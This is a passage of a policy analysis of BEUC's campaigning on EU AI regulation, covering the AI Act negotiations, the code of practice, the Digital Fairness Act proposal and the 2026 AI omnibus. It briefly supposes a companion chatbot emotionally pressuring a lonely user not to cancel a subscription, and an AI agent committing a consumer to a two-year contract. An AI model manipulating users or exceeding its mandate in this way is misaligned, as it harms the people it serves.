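In April BEUC wrote to two networks of national authorities, one for consumer protection and one for product safety. It warned that chatbots produce text that looks reliable but is often wrong, and that children are more vulnerable to this (Foo, *Consumer protection bodies urged to investigate ChatGPT, others*, Reuters). Pachl asked the consumer protection network to investigate the risks urgently and find out where these systems were in use and what remedies were available.

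In the third step, on 20 June, national consumer groups asked their own authorities to investigate. BEUC said in *Consumer groups call on regulators to investigate generative AI risks* (2023) that groups from 14 European countries were taking part, but the 14 groups it listed come from 13 countries, because two are Greek. UFC-Que Choisir in France supported the action with an article.

The Norwegian Consumer Council published a report on generative AI the same day, which gave the campaign more substance. The problems it described included inaccurate output, such as wrong medical advice from a chatbot, and image generators that sexualise women, especially women of colour. Others were closer to ordinary consumer law. For example, a chatbot that imitates human emotion could make people feel guilty about not doing something, or push them into paying for a service.

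Pachl argued that consumer, data protection and safety laws "apply to all products and services, be they AI-powered or not", though she also demanded a new law. If a chatbot tricks someone into buying a subscription, a consumer authority can already act against the company, but it has to discover the problem first and normally acts after the event. BEUC wanted the AI Act to make developers look for such problems before release.

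The authorities did little, at least on the consumer side. Niko Härting, a technology lawyer in Berlin, saw "no chance" of EU-level regulators acting while negotiations on the AI Act continued (Meyer, 2023, *OpenAI's ChatGPT faces U.S. FTC complaint, call for European regulators*). Neither of the two networks appears to have taken public enforcement action against OpenAI in response to BEUC's letters.

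Data protection authorities were quicker. Italy's authority ordered OpenAI at the end of March to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI restored ChatGPT there about a month later after changing its privacy information and age checks. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, set up a ChatGPT taskforce in April after the Italian order, so BEUC can't claim much credit for it. The Board published preliminary views in May 2024. In the US, the FTC opened an investigation into OpenAI's data practices and ChatGPT's false statements.

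### What BEUC wanted from the trilogue

Meanwhile Parliament, the Council and the Commission were negotiating the AI Act, and BEUC mostly supported Parliament's version. In BEUC's *AI Act* (2023), a letter dated 2 October, Pachl and her colleague Maryant Fernandez asked for specific rules for all generative AI. If the rules applied only to high-risk uses, they wrote, the Act would hardly cover ChatGPT and companion chatbots such as Replika.

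In BEUC's July paper, *AI Act, BEUC wants European Parliament's approach to prevail in interinstitutional negotiations*, Mangin wrote that companies that deploy generative AI should monitor its effects on consumers throughout its life and publish their risk assessments, with a short, less technical version for consumers. Companies that found a risk should release the system only if they could mitigate it.

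Later in October, leaked documents suggested that the strictest rules would cover only the largest developers. Pachl objected in BEUC's *EU risks under-regulating generative AI* (2023) that consumers needed protection whether they dealt with a large company or a small one. On the same day, about fifteen start-up associations complained that the planned duties would be too burdensome for their members. Both had a point, since a bad chatbot does the same harm to its user whoever made it, while a small developer has fewer users and much less money for compliance. The two sides agreed that the draft was unclear.

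The October letter also covered AI in general. BEUC wanted every system on the high-risk list to count as high-risk automatically, without a "filter" that let developers decide their own product was harmless. It wanted emotion recognition on that list "at the very least", after failing to get consumer uses banned. It also asked for five rights: to complain to an authority, to take an authority to court, to seek collective redress, to know when a high-risk system is in use, and to have the system's decisions explained.

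### Pachl's verdict on the final Act

Negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act in December 2023, and Pachl responded on 9 December. In BEUC's *EU rules on AI lack punch to sufficiently protect consumers* (2023), she said the Act had "both good and bad points" but that its consumer protections were "underwhelming" overall. Negotiators had not yet published a final text, so the table compares what she and BEUC said that day with the Act adopted in 2024.

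| Subject | Verdict in December 2023 | The adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Praised the ban | Bans scoring by public bodies and companies where it leads to disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context |
| Emotion recognition | Complained that it would remain legal | Bans it at work and in education, with medical and safety exceptions; treats it as high-risk elsewhere |
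| Complaints | Praised the new right | Lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account |
| Collective redress | Praised the new right | Adds the Act to the laws that consumer organisations can enforce through representative actions |
| Insurance | Said insurance using AI was high-risk | Covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance |
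| Toys | Said AI toys were not high-risk | Makes them high-risk only where AI is the toy or a safety component and toy law requires an outside check |
| Virtual assistants | Said they were not high-risk | Requires them to disclose that they are AI, but does not list them as high-risk |
| Audits of models | Complained that no independent audit was compulsory | Requires developers of the most advanced models to test them, but not to use an outside tester |

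Most of her points are right. She overstated the result on insurance, since a company that uses AI to price car or home insurance doesn't have to meet the high-risk duties. She was too pessimistic about emotion recognition, because BEUC got the fallback it had asked for in October. But the definition of emotion recognition covers only systems that infer emotions from biometric data such as a face or voice, so it excludes a chatbot that guesses a customer's mood from typed messages.

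BEUC also got four of the five rights it asked for in its October letter, counting the rights to information and explanation. It did not get the right to take a supervisory authority to court. This weakens the right to complain, because the Act itself gives consumers no remedy if their complaints are unsuccessful.

Collective redress is also less useful than it sounds, because the Act does not create a general right to damages. National law determines whether claimants have to prove fault, and there is no special EU rule to help them prove it because the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive.

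BEUC lost on the filter, which lets a developer decide that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The developer must document this assessment and register the system. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which limits the damage for consumers because the systems that worry BEUC most, such as credit scoring, nearly always involve profiling.

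The final AI Act gave Pachl some of what she wanted on generative AI. Its basic duties for general-purpose models apply to companies of any size, as she wanted, with some exemptions for open-source models. But the extra duties for the most advanced models fall mostly on large developers, and a small company that builds a companion chatbot on someone else's model may face only the disclosure rule.

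The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, but the Act does not require an outside audit before release. But developers who sign the safety chapter of the code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their most advanced models, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the independent evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early enough and still can't find a suitable evaluator.

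The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. It concentrates on the large-scale dangers of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. Manipulation overlaps with Pachl's 2023 worries, but an outside evaluator working under the code would not normally check whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice or treats some customers worse than others.

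## What has Reyna argued about AI since 2024?

In August 2024, two months after he became Director General, Agustín Reyna told Armangau and Kroet of Euronews that many AI-powered consumer products fall outside the AI Act. He concluded that general consumer law would have to cover these products, and that the Commission needed powers to enforce it. Much of what he has since said about AI follows from this position, including his opposition to the AI omnibus, which narrowed the Act further.

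### Consumer law as a fallback

Reyna's claim is true of the AI Act's strictest duties but not of the whole Act. He said the EU still had to work out how to regulate ChatGPT, although the Act already had rules for the models behind it. His point is stronger on how chatbots treat customers. For example, a companion app might tell a lonely user that it will be heartbroken if she cancels her €10-a-month subscription. The AI Act bans manipulation only where it causes or is likely to cause significant harm, and losing €10 a month probably isn't enough. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's 2005 law against misleading and aggressive selling, has no such threshold. But legislators wrote it with salespeople and advertisements in mind, and an authority would have to decide how it applies to a chatbot that imitates affection.

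The authority would also be national. Consumer authorities cooperate through an EU network, but Reyna complained that nobody has central powers to act against companies that break consumer law. He wanted a system like the one in competition law, his own speciality, where the Commission investigates and fines companies. Central enforcement makes sense for a chatbot that works the same way for customers in 27 countries.

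The Commission proposed much of this on 11 November 2026. Its Digital Fairness Act would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. This matters because the Commission can enforce only such rules, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Together with a new regulation on enforcement, the act would let the Commission investigate widespread infringements and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force, so they are unlikely to take effect before 2028.

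The day before the official text came out, Reyna called the proposal "a much-needed tool" in BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026). He talked about subscriptions that are hard to cancel, opaque ticket prices and influencers who hide their sponsors, but not about AI. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the digital rights network EDRi, praised the Commission's work but thought the proposal still left too much responsibility with users. Some critics told The Brussels Times that the Commission had chosen "to bow to the tech bros" (*European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, 2026).

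The proposal affects AI mainly through its rules on personalised prices and on AI agents, which are systems that act on someone's behalf. On prices, it is much weaker than BEUC wanted. In its March checklist, *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), BEUC asked the EU to stop companies from setting prices by tracking or profiling people, except to give discounts. The Commission would forbid such pricing only where it is reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. The trader wouldn't have to collect extra data to find out. A shop whose algorithm charges an ordinary adult more because she seems to be in a hurry would probably not break this rule.

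BEUC asked the EU to check how consumer law applies when an AI agent makes or changes a contract, to keep existing rights, and to protect people against "unexpected AI actions". For example, an agent asked to find a cheap broadband deal might sign a consumer up for two years. The seller has to state the contract's length beforehand, but only the agent has read it. The consumer can normally withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days. If she notices later, it is much less clear whether she, the seller or the agent's developer should bear the cost.

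Domínguez de Olazábal lists agents among the problems the proposal tackles. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) were not ready to judge whether the proposal would protect consumers well in this area. Reyna does not appear to have commented on agents in his own name, so the checklist is the best guide to his view.

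### The Paris argument

France hosted the AI Action Summit, an international meeting of governments and companies, on 10 and 11 February 2025. BEUC sat on the committee that advised the organisers, and Reyna addressed world leaders at President Macron's state dinner. A week later he wrote a post on BEUC's blog, *Our takeaway from the AI Action Summit* (2025), arguing in its subtitle that consumer protection "isn't what is holding Europe back in AI".

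Reyna bases his argument on trust. He wrote that AI will succeed only if consumers use it, and that they must be protected if they are to use it and benefit from it. Goyens had said nearly the same in 2020, and the same objection applies to both, that people use plenty of services they don't trust. The argument is stronger for AI agents than for free chatbots, because most people would want to know who pays for mistakes before they let an agent spend their money.

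Reyna added a point about competition that Goyens had not stressed. He thought regulation keeps markets open and stops AI from becoming a tool for concentrating economic and political power. Whether regulation has that effect depends on the rule, since large companies can usually afford compliance more easily than small ones.

Reyna blamed the barriers that still divide the EU's single market, rather than consumer law, and attributed most of them to business practices and national protectionism. He gave no figures for this. The AI Act is some evidence for his view, because a start-up that meets one EU law doesn't have to study 27 national ones. But in 2021 BEUC asked for member states to be able to restrict AI further than the Act does, and every country that did so would add to the fragmentation Reyna complains about. BEUC can reasonably want both a more unified market and room for stricter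 national rules, but there is a trade-off between them.

He then discussed investment, an unusual topic for a consumer group writing about AI. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, but Reyna thought household savings could do far more. The post gives Europeans' cash and bank deposits in 2023 as "€11.626 billion". The point must be a thousands separator, making the total about €11.6 trillion, because the figure as printed would be only €26 for each of the 450 million consumers he mentions, instead of roughly €26,000. Von der Leyen's €200 billion is less than 2% of that total.

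Deposits made up 31.2% of household financial assets in Europe and 12.7% in the US. Reyna said this was because Americans have better investment products. He wanted decent returns, suitable tax incentives and an end to national subsidies for some of the worst products.

This might be good advice for savers, but it is a weak plan for financing European AI. Americans hold more shares partly because many of them save for retirement through investment accounts. A European who moves her savings into a global share fund will put more money into American technology companies than European ones. Someone would have to steer the money to European AI, and savers would then carry the risk that the AI companies fail.

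In the last part of the post, headed "Enforce, baby, enforce", Reyna argued that companies from the US, Europe and China must all follow the same rules in the single market, and that this needs more central enforcement, for example in consumer law. Honest companies have an interest in this too, because they lose business to rivals that ignore the rules.

### Does regulation slow AI down?

Reyna was partly answering JD Vance's speech at the summit. According to Reyna, Vance named the AI Act, the GDPR and the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms) as barriers to innovation for American firms. Vance also warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and complained about what the GDPR costs smaller companies. The complaint about costs is harder to dismiss than the general warning, because European start-ups had made a similar complaint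 about the AI Act in 2023.

European companies made a similar case. In July 2025 more than 40 chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act's main duties for two years because the rules were unclear and overlapping. Their complaint about complexity is somewhat similar to Reyna's about fragmentation, but unlike him, they thought the rules themselves were part of the problem.

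In 2020 Ipsos surveyed European companies for the Commission about what deters them from using AI. The most common obstacles were difficulty hiring people with the right skills (57%) and the cost of adopting the technology (52%). Fewer firms named liability for possible damage (33%) or the need for new laws or regulations (29%).

This supports a modest version of Reyna's claim, that regulation is not the main thing holding firms back. It does not show that regulation is harmless, since about three in ten is a lot of companies. The survey also predates the AI Act and covered firms that might use AI, while most of the Act's duties fall on firms that develop it. Mistral's objections could be sound even if the average manufacturer's main problem is a shortage of engineers.

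### The omnibus proposal of November 2025

The chief executives got part of what they wanted. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. One part was the AI omnibus, and another would change the GDPR.

The Commission wanted the delay mainly because the technical standards for meeting the high-risk requirements were late, as were some of the national authorities meant to supervise companies. Without standards, a bank would have to prove that its credit scoring system was accurate and well documented before anyone had settled what counts as proof. The Commission therefore wanted the high-risk duties to start once the standards and other support were ready, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. It also wanted to cut administrative costs.

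Reyna said the plan could "only be read as deregulation almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". In *EU’s plan to simplify digital laws to benefit mainly large companies* (2025), BEUC objected to the delay and to letting companies use personal data for AI without consent. It also complained that the Commission had not consulted properly or gathered enough evidence. It welcomed only a planned review of EU digital law as a whole.

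The remark about Big Tech is fair for personal data, because the companies with the most data would gain the most, but it fits the rest of the package much less well. Many of the companies that got more time to comply with the rules on high-risk systems are European banks, insurers and manufacturers. The Commission also offered lighter duties to companies far smaller than Google, the "small mid-caps" with 250 to 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million.

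BEUC made more careful objections in its February 2026 position paper. These were the most important:

- Developers that use the Act's filter to exempt a listed system have to register it publicly, and the Commission wanted to drop this duty. BEUC replied that developers already have to write their reasons down, so registering them costs little, and that without a register nobody outside could see how often companies exempt themselves.
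- BEUC opposed the lighter duties for small mid-caps, because a firm with 300 employees can score the credit of millions of people.
- Companies had a duty to make sure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. The Commission wanted public authorities merely to encourage this.
- The Commission wanted to let more companies use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias in AI. BEUC feared that companies would keep the data and use it for other things.

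The objection on sensitive data is the least convincing of the four. It is difficult to check whether a lender discriminates against an ethnic group without knowing which applicants belong to it. BEUC suggested methods that do not need such data, but an investigator would often still want them to confirm the result.

BEUC did support one part of the proposal. The Commission wanted its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, to oversee AI systems whose developer also makes the underlying model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. This was close to the central enforcement Reyna had asked for in Paris. BEUC warned that "One bottleneck should not replace another" and made its support conditional on the office getting enough staff and money and on national authorities keeping their role.

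### Parliament's vote in March 2026

Parliament adopted its position on 26 March 2026. It kept the registration duty, which BEUC welcomed, and added a ban on AI that generates sexually explicit deepfakes. Reyna said the ban "addresses serious harms faced by consumers".

He was much less happy with Parliament's plan to take AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws out of the AI Act's direct scope. In BEUC's *Narrowed AI Act scope risks fragmentation and leaves major consumer risks unaddressed* (2026), Reyna named toys, smartwatches and medical devices as products that could escape the highest standards. Supporters of the change argued that a manufacturer should not have to satisfy two sets of safety rules for one product. BEUC answered that the product laws don't deal with the risks of AI. For example, a talking doll could pass tests for small parts and toxic paint and still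 give a child dangerous advice.

BEUC supported the deepfake ban only "cautiously" and explained why in its *AI Omnibus* (2026), a two-page list of requests for the trilogue that April. It worried that the wording might affect open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. If a ban covers every system capable of producing such images, the developer of a general image model could be breaking the law because of what a stranger does with a copy. BEUC wanted legislators to check for such effects first.

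### The deal and the new deadlines

Negotiators had hoped to finish in late April, but they disagreed about which products should stay in the Act, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They reached a deal early on 7 May 2026. BEUC's press release that day said they had "adopted" the omnibus, but this was only a political agreement. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, according to BEUC's *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026). The EU published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It delayed the first high-risk duties less than a week before they would have applied on 2 August.

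The table compares what BEUC asked for in its February and April papers with the result.

| Subject | BEUC's request | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems, by use | No delay; failing that, one that is unconditional and cannot be renewed | Duties apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months late |
| High-risk systems, in products | The same | Duties apply from 2 August 2028, a year late |
| Products in the Act's scope | Keep them all | Keeps medical devices and toys; exempts machinery |
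| Register of self-exempted systems | Keep it, with detailed entries | Keeps it, with less information |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | Apply it by November 2026 | Gave existing systems until 2 December 2026 |
| Small mid-caps | No lighter duties | Gives them lighter duties |
| Sexual deepfakes | Ban harmful practices, but check for side effects | Bans AI for non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material from 2 December 2026 |

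BEUC got more from the negotiations than Reyna's reaction suggests. In BEUC's *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* (2026), he said the AI Omnibus deal "rolls back key consumer protections" and created "dangerous loopholes". In the same press release, BEUC admitted that the negotiations had blocked the most harmful changes, and it welcomed the decisions on toys, medical devices, registration and labelling. Reyna also made the AI Act sound newer than it was when he said in May that the protections had "barely been adopted a year ago", as the Act had by then been in force for 21 months.

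His strongest objection was to the delay. If a faulty system refuses someone a loan in early 2027, a protection that starts that December won't help them. The Commission had a good reason to wait for the standards, but it didn't need to delay the parts of the law that don't depend on them, such as the right to an explanation.

The exemption for machinery worried BEUC because it covers machines people use at home or depend on every day. The safety of a robotic lawnmower's AI, for instance, now depends mainly on machinery law. According to the Council's press release on the final vote, the Commission can add AI safety requirements to machinery law for systems that would count as high-risk. The exemption may make little practical difference if the Commission does so before August 2028, but otherwise it will leave the gap BEUC warned about.

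BEUC also objected that the Commission can limit some of the Act's core duties through delegated acts, which change details of a law without a full new vote. BEUC does not oppose flexible rules in general, and in 2021 it complained that a fixed list of risky uses would go out of date. Delegated acts can strengthen or weaken the Act, and after the omnibus Reyna expected the Commission to use them to weaken it.

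EuroCommerce, which represents retailers in Brussels, supported the May agreement as long as it brought simplification and clarity, EUbusiness reported. Reyna also judged the agreement by whether it simplified the law, but he thought the rushed process had made the law more complex.

### After the omnibus

The GDPR part of the package is still under negotiation, and Reyna has urged legislators to "avoid making the same mistakes" with it. BEUC's main concern is a proposal to let companies train AI on personal data on the basis of "legitimate interest", which allows a company to use someone's data without asking if its reasons outweigh that person's interests. People can object, but companies could use the data of anyone who doesn't, whereas a consent requirement would keep data out of the training unless the person agreed. Most people never change a default setting, so the proposal could matter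 more to consumers than anything in the AI omnibus.

Michael McGrath, the commissioner for consumer protection, rejected Reyna's description of the package. "Simplification for the European Commission does not mean deregulation," he told a privacy conference in November 2026, according to *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (Duball, 2026). Neither man is entirely right about the AI omnibus. It simplifies the rules by asking for less information in a register, but it also removes duties by exempting a category of products, even if another law may later replace those duties.

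BEUC has continued to campaign on particular AI products. On 15 July 2026, according to its list of letters, it joined groups including those representing doctors, pharmacists and hospitals in asking the EU to keep medical devices in the AI Act. The omnibus had just kept them in, but BEUC evidently didn't consider the matter settled. In October it wrote to McGrath, Virkkunen and the head of the European Data Protection Board about smart glasses. BEUC's *Covert surveillance through “smart” glasses must not become the norm in Europe* warns that hidden cameras with AI features could make covert surveillance normal. Unlike in most of the problems Reyna has raised, the person who needs protection is often a passer-by who never bought the product.
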